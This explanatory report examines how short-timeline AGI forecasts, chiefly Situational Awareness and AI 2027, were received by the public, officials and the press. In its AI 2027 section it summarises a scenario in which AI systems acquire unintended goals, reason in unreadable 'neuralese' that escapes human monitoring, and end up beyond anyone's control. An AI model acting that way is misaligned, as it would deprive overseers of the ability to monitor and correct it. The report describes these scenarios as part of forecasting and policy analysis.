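# How the public, officials, journalists and researchers have reacted to short-timeline AI forecasts

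## What a short-timeline forecast is and how its reception can be measured

A short-timeline forecast is a dated claim that artificial intelligence (AI) has at least a substantial chance of changing the world greatly within about five years. Most such forecasts concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people, or of superintelligence, AI that can do nearly all of it much better than the best people. Researchers, company heads, former employees and officials have made many of these forecasts since 2024. A government elected today may face the consequences before it leaves office if one of them is right, but will have spent money and political capital on something that did not happen if it prepares for one that is wrong. Whether people have heard of a forecast, whether they believe it and whether they act on it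 are separate questions that need different kinds of evidence.

### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from a research organisation that tests AI models, lists several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI in 2023 and put the chatbots of the day at the lowest, "Emerging". Others prefer an economic threshold, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and scores AI from 0 to 100% on the same batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Two forecasters who both write "AGI by 2029" may therefore be predicting very different things.

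Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, nevertheless defends the term "AGI". In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley and plan for it, but once they are inside it they cannot say at which step they entered. This difficulty has already arisen with AI. Ord mentions an article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems qualify as AGI. He sets the bar higher but grants that the point is debatable.

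Many short timelines rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says it has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable. Anyone who expects AI to reach it soon can reasonably expect years of progress to fit into months. Ord is doubtful, and argues in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that writing code may not be the slow part of AI research, and that progress could flatten off even if AI took over the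 rest.

Defining a "short" timeline as five years is a recent convention. Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify a more than 10% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2036. According to Ord, before ChatGPT was released, "short" meant ten to twenty years. Many people who now say ten to twenty years are considered sceptics.

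### The forms a forecast takes

Different forms of forecast require readers to trust different things. A scenario forecast describes a dated sequence of events, and the reader has to trust that each step follows plausibly from the last. The sequence is only one of many possible paths, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) acknowledged of *AI 2027*. Detail makes a scenario easier to picture and to check afterwards, but it also makes that exact path less likely. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. Some scenarios are meant for testing policies and are not forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five futures, from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can test a policy against each.

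An essay usually argues from trends. Anthropic, for instance, reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. The reader must trust that the trend will continue and that it leads to AGI, although nobody knows what length of task would amount to AGI. A reader of a table of probabilities must instead trust that the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. A single event cannot confirm this, so the reader has to rely on the forecaster's record on other questions.

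A chief executive's remark is the shortest form of forecast and reaches the most people for its length. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. He sees models before the public does, but he also has a company to finance, so listeners have to judge both his knowledge and his candour. An insider who issues a warning may lack the commercial motive, but often cannot publish the evidence and may have seen only a small part of one company.

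An audit is meant to reduce the amount of trust required, because an outsider examines what the company would otherwise describe for itself. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) covers a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers found that policymakers depend too much on companies' voluntary disclosures about the automation of AI research. In one such disclosure, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Readers outside the company cannot check either number. Even with an audit, they would have to trust that the auditor was independent and that the company gave the auditor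 the necessary access.

### One forecast, two dates

Suppose a forecaster publishes these invented chances for the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 17% | 25% |
| 2028 | 14% | 39% |
| 2029 | 11% | 50% |
| Later, or never | 50% | |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027, provided that the 50% that falls after 2029 is spread thinly over many years. The median, the point by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance, falls at the end of 2029. A headline above this table could accurately give either year, but readers would not learn from it that the forecaster sees a 75% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

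If 2027 ends without arrival and the forecaster learns nothing else, the first 25 percentage points are gone and the other 75 have to be scaled up to 100. The chance for 2028 becomes 14/75, or about 19%, and the chance for 2029 becomes 11/75, or about 15%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from one in two to one in three, so the median moves into the 2030s or beyond. The forecaster then announces a later date without having changed their mind about the technology, and many readers will take it for a retreat.

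Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way. Ord reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo that peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median in 2030 and a tail running past 2050. The most likely period also depends on the unit of time. The most likely year in that forecast falls in the current American presidential term, but arrival is more likely in the next term, at 35% against 28%. Ord thinks no single number can summarize such a forecast. He writes that most people read a named year as the time when they may start complaining, though academics may hope they will read it as a median.

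### The early missed dates

AI researchers gave people grounds for complaint early on. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem and would write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the list. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon also wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Communications of the ACM dates that line to 1965 and cites it as proof that the pioneers overpromised. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and finds the claim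 milder in context, since Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. By the mid-1970s most researchers had grown wary of making such promises, and in 1984 a panel of senior researchers used the phrase "AI winter" to warn of the disappointment that inflated expectations could bring. In an email exchange published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

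Missed dates have served as a reason for doubt ever since. They justify distrust of forecasts that confidently name a year, but they are weak evidence that the event will never come, since a computer did eventually take the chess title. Early researchers also disagreed about timing. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% of whom put human-level machines more than fifty years away. Forecasters have also underestimated the speed of progress. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It, cites superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

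### Notice, belief and action

The reception of a forecast has three levels: whether people have heard of it, whether they find it credible, and whether they make different decisions because of it.

Notice is the easiest to count, using views, downloads and press mentions. Scholars of public policy have a standard method for counting mentions. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted how often epidemic diseases came up in *New York Times* headlines and opening paragraphs and in the *Congressional Record*, quarter by quarter from 1995 to 2020. Anyone can run the same search for a forecast's title. These counts do not distinguish people who read the forecast from those who closed the page after a paragraph, or praise from ridicule. Policy attention is the time and visible effort that officials give to a subject in hearings, speeches, bills and briefings. It is stronger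 evidence than notice because officials have little time to spare, but it does not by itself change any rule or budget.

Evidence of belief comes from polls, officials' stated views, and bets or probabilities that people put on record. The wording of a poll question matters a good deal, since a person can worry about AI and still think the forecast date is absurd. Public statements of belief are also easy to make and sometimes benefit the speaker, so they may not show what the speaker believes. In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts.

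Signs of action include a changed budget, a new law, a postponed product or a job change, but a change alone does not show that a forecast caused it. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it, because many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. The same caution applies to companies. After Anthropic's report, the Japanese firm Sakana AI opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, and *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) counts it among those taking advantage of the subject's sudden prominence. To judge whether the report influenced Sakana, one would need to know what the firm would have done without it.

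People sometimes act on a forecast without believing it. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor has good reason to prepare, even while thinking that it probably will not erupt. An official who thinks a short-timeline forecast has a one in five chance of being right is in the same position. Others believe the forecast but do nothing, often because they have no measure ready to adopt.

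### Why attention fades without action

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory to explain that gap. In his 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda of the American federal government, he described three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice, policies that specialists work out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the national mood. Major change needs all three to meet during a brief "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* why this is rare. Attention can jump to a new problem overnight, but a workable solution has to circulate for years among staff, academics and lobbyists, who modify it until it looks feasible and affordable. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Those who succeed tend to be what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, people who already have a solution and wait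 for a problem to attach it to. Officials may even stay focused on a problem only when they know that a solution exists.

A forecaster who predicts a danger and gives a date for it contributes only to the problem stream. A five-year forecast may also leave too little time for a serious proposal to mature. Even if the issue reaches the agenda, a law may not follow. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that splits Kingdon's window in two. The first opening tends to produce a commitment to act, which different people then have to negotiate into law. Signé also reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and Congress, which found that public attention to AI influenced legislators when it concerned the economy but not when it concerned ethics. If that holds generally, a forecast about jobs should have more influence in Congress than one about loss of control.

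Disasters sometimes bring the streams together. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or shows that it could happen, concentrates that harm on a place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also meet the definition but seldom change the law, because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the cause.

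A forecast fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly. It describes harm that has not happened, usually in no particular place, and specialists tend to know of it well before the public does. It more closely resembles the slow accumulation of statistics that reveals an epidemic. Kingdon's definition was looser and included any powerful symbol that catches on, which could cover a memorable year in a forecast. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, favors dropping symbols from the concept, and even Kingdon held that they mostly reinforce what people already vaguely sense. Both scholars' work is compatible with the pattern Anthony Downs described in 1972, in which "alarmed discovery" of a problem is followed by waning interest as the costs of solving it become plain. Forecasts are especially vulnerable to that decline because there are no victims or wreckage to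 renew the alarm.

### Separating a forecast from the events around it

When officials act after a forecast, the forecast may have had little to do with it. Birkland points to research showing that the civilian nuclear option was, for practical purposes, dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe killed the American nuclear industry. Many provisions of the USA Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, had been on conservative wish lists for years. An apparently unrelated series of anthrax attacks had also begun within weeks of the hijackings, so nobody can neatly divide the resulting alarm between the two.

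The same problem is worse in AI policy because forecasts, products and incidents arrive so close together. In June 2026 Anthropic published its report on recursive self-improvement. Around the same time, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, on national security grounds that it did not define. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* discusses both in a few paragraphs. A senator who called for a hearing that month could have been responding to the report, the order, the models or all of them. A striking new model also prompts both forecasts and official concern, so the two would rise together even if no official had read a forecast.

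A forecast's influence on policy is easier to show if an official cites it in a speech or memo, or if a bill borrows its milestones. A draft of the same bill that predates the forecast counts heavily against any claim of influence. Survey experiments can measure a forecast's effect on ordinary readers by randomly assigning who reads which text, but researchers cannot randomly assign forecasts to legislatures.

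## Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay, and Washington's race with China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI could arrive by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, and that the US government would have to take charge of AI development before China caught up. That November a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Later writers cite the two together, but the resemblance does not show that the essays led to the recommendation.

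Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* relates his account that he had asked outsiders for comments on a safety document and the company regarded this as a leak. He had an insider's knowledge, but he also stood to gain if investors came to share his view, because he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay. He said the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

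### Counting orders of magnitude

The argument for 2027 is in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or "OOMs", each a tenfold increase. He works out how many OOMs separated OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from GPT-4 (2023), then asks how many more the next four years would bring.

Aschenbrenner starts with computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2. Growth over the longer term was slower, roughly threefold a year, and came mainly from companies spending more. Aschenbrenner thought a further 100-fold increase was very likely by the end of 2027. He called a 1,000-fold increase plausible, though it would take a cluster of chips costing $100 billion or more.

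Aschenbrenner also counts algorithmic efficiency, because better methods can train an equally good model with less computation. In image recognition, researchers cut the computation required by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI found a similar but less certain rate for language models. Halving the computation needed has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so Aschenbrenner adds the gains from chips and algorithms together as "effective compute".

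| OOMs gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027, as argued in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

The best guess of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a 100,000-fold increase, depends on the higher figure for computing power. Half an OOM a year from each source would give only 4 OOMs over four years, a 10,000-fold increase.

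Aschenbrenner calls a third kind of gain "unhobbling". It comes from changes that get more out of an existing model, such as training it on human ratings of its answers, letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. These gains do not fit into the sum. On METR's tests of independent work, such changes raised GPT-4's score from 5% for the raw model to 20% at release and nearly 40% by 2024. Aschenbrenner expected large gains from longer thinking time. GPT-4 could make coherent use of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human work. A model that could use millions would do several months' work. The chatbot would then become a "drop-in remote worker" that reads a company's documents and works alone for weeks.

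Aschenbrenner ends his argument with an analogy. He writes that GPT-2 had roughly the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 those of a smart high-school student, so another jump of that size should produce something as capable as an expert with a PhD. He defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He suggests that hundreds of millions of copies might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. His confidence varies within the chapter. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" at the start and writes near the end that "we are on course" for it, but soon afterward he warns that the error bars are large and that progress could stall for lack of training data.

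An addendum to Situational Awareness explains why Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI either soon or much later. He argued that companies could raise spending on a single cluster to perhaps a trillion dollars by 2030 but hardly beyond, because the economy could not afford much more. AI would therefore gain about ten orders of magnitude of effective compute in the 2020s, and progress would then slow. He concluded that the single most likely year for AGI was late in the decade, but allowed that people could reasonably disagree about the median.

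### Why the government would take over

A later chapter, *The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner calls the claim descriptive. He compares the change he expects in Washington to March 2020, when officials who had been dismissing Covid shut the country down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects the mood to become "somber" around 2026 or 2027, as AI systems begin to do things that frighten people. He suggests that outright nationalisation might be unnecessary, since the leading labs could merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

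He recommends such a project as well as predicting it. He argues that startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. If the project is inevitable, he adds, it is better to start early than late.

*The Free World Must Prevail* is about China. Aschenbrenner granted that Chinese models were at best equal to those of second-tier American labs. But he argued that China could already make adequate chips, had built about as much new electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and could steal the algorithms. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might decide a war. He cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground campaign.

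People who work on national security could use Situational Awareness far more easily than a forecast about test scores, because it gave them a rival they already knew, secrets to protect and a precedent familiar to American officials. It also offered a policy to go with the problem, which a bare forecast lacks, according to Kingdon's theory.

### How the essay spread

Within three weeks of the essay's publication, Axios listed ten takeaways from it in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Axios called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley but warned that it relied on "lots of speculation and projection". In September the economist Erik Brynjolfsson held a public conversation with Aschenbrenner (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024).

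The best-known reader close to the incoming administration was Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, who shared the essay on social media. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, an online forum thread, one commenter guessed, on what they called a gut instinct, that her post might have mattered more than the commission's report because her father values personal loyalty so highly. Her post shows that she had noticed the essay, but it is weak evidence of what anyone in the administration believed.

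### The Manhattan Project recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024 and approved by all 12 members, makes 32 recommendations and marks ten as the most important. The first is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and would provide funding, though the Commission did not specify how much. The defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the federal system for defence orders.

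The Commission offers little evidence for this recommendation. The recommendation gives no year for AGI, and its definition does not distinguish systems "as good as" people from systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The relevant chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, finds that the United States leads in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that China is having "mixed success". Its key findings do not include a claim that China is trying to build AGI. The full report, almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only where the Commission recommends racing to build it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

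The link to Aschenbrenner is an inference. The Commission says it based the chapter on a hearing in February 2024, four months before the essay appeared, and on consultations with experts and open-source research. The report was current to 11 October, so the commissioners had time to read the essay, and some of the experts may have read it. But the recommendation, the key findings and the chapter's account of its sources do not mention it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that calls for the government to help secure AI research, cites the essay, Ivanka Trump's post and the Commission together. It credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of such a project into the mainstream, but also notes that AI circles in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years, so the Commission could have got the idea from someone else.

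Aschenbrenner wanted the state in charge largely because he did not trust companies with security, command or safety. The Commission's recommendation, by contrast, sets no conditions on any of these and would mostly pay the companies to go faster.

### Objections to the trend lines

Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the essay drew conclusions from real trends that those trends could not support. He first criticized its comparison of AI models to schoolchildren. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which most teenagers cannot, but a teenager would not invent court cases for a legal brief. If people and models have such different strengths, a jump from "preschooler" to "high schooler" is no basis for predicting the next jump. Aschenbrenner himself had called the comparison "difficult and flawed" before relying on it.

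Kannegieter also denied that language models could reason. His evidence included a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. He pointed to estimates that good public training data could run out around 2028, and he thought Aschenbrenner's answer was mostly faith that researchers would find a way round the problem. He complained that the 165-page essay mentioned hallucination, the invention of false but plausible output, only once. For comparison, he cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 AI could automate complex knowledge work such as their own.

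Aschenbrenner offered a partial reply in the essay. When researchers released a test of competition mathematics in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and the researchers thought progress would require new algorithms. Models reached 50% within about a year and passed 90% by 2024. Aschenbrenner concluded from such cases that one should never bet against deep learning. They are a good reason to distrust claims that AI will never do something, but they do not show when it will.

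The objection about reasoning now looks much weaker. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to think at length before answering, and in July 2025 AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The objection to the analogy still has force, because excelling at mathematics does not show that a model can do everything an AI researcher does.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

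Other critics worried less about the date than about what officials might do if they believed it. Kannegieter warned that leaders who think an existential contest will end within a few years can rationalise almost anything. His precedents were the red scares and the domino theory, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. An even closer precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians justified a large build-up by citing a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

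A forecast that the United States and China will race to AGI can help bring that race about. If an American commission announces that China is racing and that the United States must win, Chinese leaders, who may have regarded AI mainly as an industry, learn that their rival intends to acquire a decisive weapon. They could then start their own programme, which American officials would cite as proof that the forecast was right. Much of this depends on whether China was already racing. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed at world leadership by 2030, but its targets were those of an industrial policy, such as a domestic industry worth a trillion yuan. Aschenbrenner did not claim that the race was under way either, and wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI.

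Aschenbrenner argued that China would recognize the importance of advanced AI whatever Washington said, because it could see the startling models and trillion-dollar investments for itself. He dismissed a treaty as unstable because a lead of a few months might be decisive, giving each side a strong reason to cheat. He therefore thought safety depended on an American lead. A two-year lead would let the United States spend six months making sure its systems were under control, but a two-month lead would leave no time to pause. Once victory was certain, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs.

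This argument is serious, but its premise weakens it. If a lead in superintelligence would let one country disarm another, the country that is behind has strong reasons to race harder, steal or sabotage. Situational Awareness itself warns of strong incentives for a first strike. Security at the labs might protect the lead, but announcing a national race would make it harder to keep. If China does start a crash programme, it will be difficult to tell whether it is responding to American rhetoric or to American AI models.

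Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the idea that anyone could win the race. He called it "scientific fraud" for the Commission to suggest that AGI was almost certainly controllable. He thought the project would probably produce an uncontrollable intelligence far greater than our own and leave the country's nuclear and financial systems exposed to it. Aschenbrenner agreed that reliable control was an unsolved problem but thought it could be solved with time. The race has still remained central to the debate. It drives much of the plot of *AI 2027*, and President Trump has also appealed to it.

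### The dated claims by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's most accurate forecasts were about investment. In his chapter on computing clusters, he projected that worldwide AI investment would rise from $150 billion in 2024 to about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion a year by 2027. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that AI data centres will cost $400 billion in 2026, and thinks investment of more than $1 trillion a year is possible by 2028. Metatrends' *Supersonic Tsunami*, an investor's newsletter, puts planned capital spending by five American companies at about $690 billion, most of it for AI. Fortune's October figures for four of those companies total up to $740 billion.

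AI revenue appears to have fallen short of Aschenbrenner's projection. He assumed revenue would keep doubling every six months, which would bring a single large technology company $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* reports an estimate of $175 billion a year for generative AI across the whole industry, counting each customer's dollar only once. One company would need about 57% of that total to meet the projection.

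Aschenbrenner's prediction that machines would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 was vague, but the mathematics results and the growing use of AI to write software support it. His prediction of AGI by 2027 is still unresolved, with about a year remaining, though Anthropic had not reached full recursive self-improvement by June 2026.

Congress has not created the programme that the Commission asked for, and private companies still build the leading American models. The period in which Aschenbrenner expected a government project has only just begun. In January 2025, traders in a small play-money market, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, put the chance of such a project at 35%, under strict criteria that included moving at least 200 researchers to a secure location.

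### Notice, belief and action in this case

*Situational Awareness* drew a lot of attention for such a long document, at least among people who already followed AI or national security. Stock Alarm, which sells a service to investors, claims that people in the White House and at every leading lab have read the essay, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for either claim.

Whether people believed the essay's forecast is harder to establish. The 12 votes were for a whole report on China, and a commissioner could support an AGI programme without expecting AGI by 2027. Investors in Aschenbrenner's fund gave stronger evidence of belief because they risked money. The wider boom in data-centre construction is not similar evidence, because it began before he wrote the essay. The essay cites both Amazon's purchase of a data-centre site beside a nuclear plant and reports of a $100 billion cluster planned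 by Microsoft and OpenAI.

The government went no further than the recommendation, which gave the idea more standing but no funding. Researchers then began to plan for a possible state-led project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (July 2025) takes the Commission's proposal as a sign that the government may seek greater control, and considers how to make such a project safe. At the time, companies were still doing most of the work on AGI with little public oversight.

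## Who read AI 2027, and how it was written to be read

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast in which an American company automates AI research during 2027 and builds superintelligence soon afterwards. Five writers published it on 3 April 2025, ten months after *Situational Awareness*. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, as Aschenbrenner had, and rivalry with China is central to both works. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and Vice President JD Vance said in an interview in May that he had read it. There is much weaker evidence that it changed any decision in Washington.

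### The plot and its two endings

The story begins in mid-2025, when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, impress people in demonstrations but disappoint them at work. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the biggest data centres in the world and uses its AI for AI research. China concentrates its computing power to catch up, then steals one of OpenBrain's models. The American president retaliates with a cyberattack, and OpenBrain signs an extensive contract with the Defense Department. Early in 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, an AI as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper. By the middle of the year AI is doing all of OpenBrain's research, and staff then find signs that the newest system may not have the goals they tried to give it.

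The story splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain applies a superficial fix and continues at full speed. In the "slowdown" ending, it investigates, accepts some delay and corrects the underlying fault. Kokotajlo described what happens next in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. In both endings, an army of superintelligent AIs spends 2028 building weapons and factories for the United States while China does much the same with its own, and the two countries eventually make a deal instead of going to war. In the race ending, people discover too late that nobody controls the AIs they have put in charge of everything. In the slowdown ending, a small committee of company executives and government officials, including the president, is in control, and most people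 do very well, but only because the committee chooses to let them.

### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which participants play companies and governments and choose their moves, and on comments from more than 100 people. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The race ending is therefore closer to a forecast than the slowdown ending is, though AI 2027 presents the two to readers as equal alternatives.

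The team included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting tournament run by RAND, a research institute; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress; and Romeo Dean, who was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material in a livelier style.

AI 2027 has five research supplements, which cover the growth of computing power, when a superhuman coder might arrive, how fast AI might progress after that, what goals AIs might acquire, and how well AI companies can protect their models from theft. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander complained that many readers had missed the supplements, though he thought they raised the scenario above a "cool story".

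The speed of progress matters most to the plot. Lifland explained to Frazier that AI researchers choose an experiment, write the code for it, run it and interpret the result. A superhuman coder takes over only the coding, but this still helps a lot, because researchers can run valuable experiments that would have taken too long to program and can catch bugs before they waste computing time. AI 2027 estimates how much such a coder would speed up research, then how soon that faster research would produce an AI that could do the whole job. It repeats the calculation for each further milestone and reaches superintelligence in about a year, because every gain speeds up work on the next. According to Alexander, the team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no additional computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Critics have since disputed whether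 gains of that size can compound so far.

### What the form does for a reader

When *AI 2027* appeared, there were already estimates of when AGI would arrive and essays on whether the government should take charge of it, but Kokotajlo thought that nobody had shown how it would all fit together. *AI 2027* spends a page or two on each period and, towards the end, on each month, with statistics that change as the reader scrolls. Its narrative form also makes it easier to listen to than a probability distribution would be. Frazier, a law professor, told the authors that he had listened to part of it at 1.25 speed while out running.

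*AI 2027* also makes the story easier to follow by centring it on one named company. It invents OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, though the name still brings OpenAI to mind, and puts its rivals three to nine months behind. The reader can then follow one firm's decisions and see who could have decided differently. Alexander also hoped researchers would remember the story. In the race ending, the AIs stop reasoning in English and think in "neuralese", a code of raw numbers that people cannot read. In the slowdown ending, the company keeps them reasoning in English so that people can monitor them, although they perform somewhat worse. If a real laboratory ever faces that choice, Alexander wanted someone in the room to remember that choosing neuralese doomed humanity in *AI 2027*.

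Readers can use the numbers to check the story against events. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and OpenBrain's first big model, Agent-1, takes 4×10²⁷, or 200 times as many. A footnote forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on a test of basic computer tasks, on which skilled people typically score 70%. AI 2027 also forecasts that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem when the polling firm Gallup asks in 2027, partly because the most frightening systems will still be secret.

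Readers also had a track record to consider. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a less elaborate scenario that foresaw models reasoning step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that it got many things wrong. A forecaster's own selection of correct predictions is weaker evidence than a tournament ranking like Lifland's, which compares many people on the same questions. But few other forecasters had written anything so specific that early.

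Writing a scenario can also persuade the writer. Kokotajlo described workshops in which people wrote down the advances they expected in the next few years, left a gap of about fifteen years, and then wrote that superintelligence arrived. Several decided that the gap made no sense and shortened their timelines. The exercise is a useful check on vague thinking, but it probably favours early dates, because delays are hard to fit into a plot. One reader wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest postponed the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that if each such shock had a 30% chance, a story made of the most likely events would leave them all out. If the three are independent, however, the chance of at least one is 66%. A scenario built one likely step at a time therefore tends to place events earlier than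 its writers' median forecast.

### Journalists, podcasters and researchers

Journalists already knew Kokotajlo. *The New York Times* had reported in 2024 on his criticism of OpenAI, and its technology podcast, Hard Fork, had him on to discuss the scenario. On 15 May 2025 the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a long conversation with him, which circulates as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). The headline gave "Total A.I. Domination" as the forecast for 2027, and a line beneath it suggested that losing your job might be the best case. One of Douthat's opening questions was when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, would be fully operational. A reader who stopped there would have learned the year and the catastrophe, but not that 2027 was only the most likely year or that the scenario had a second ending.

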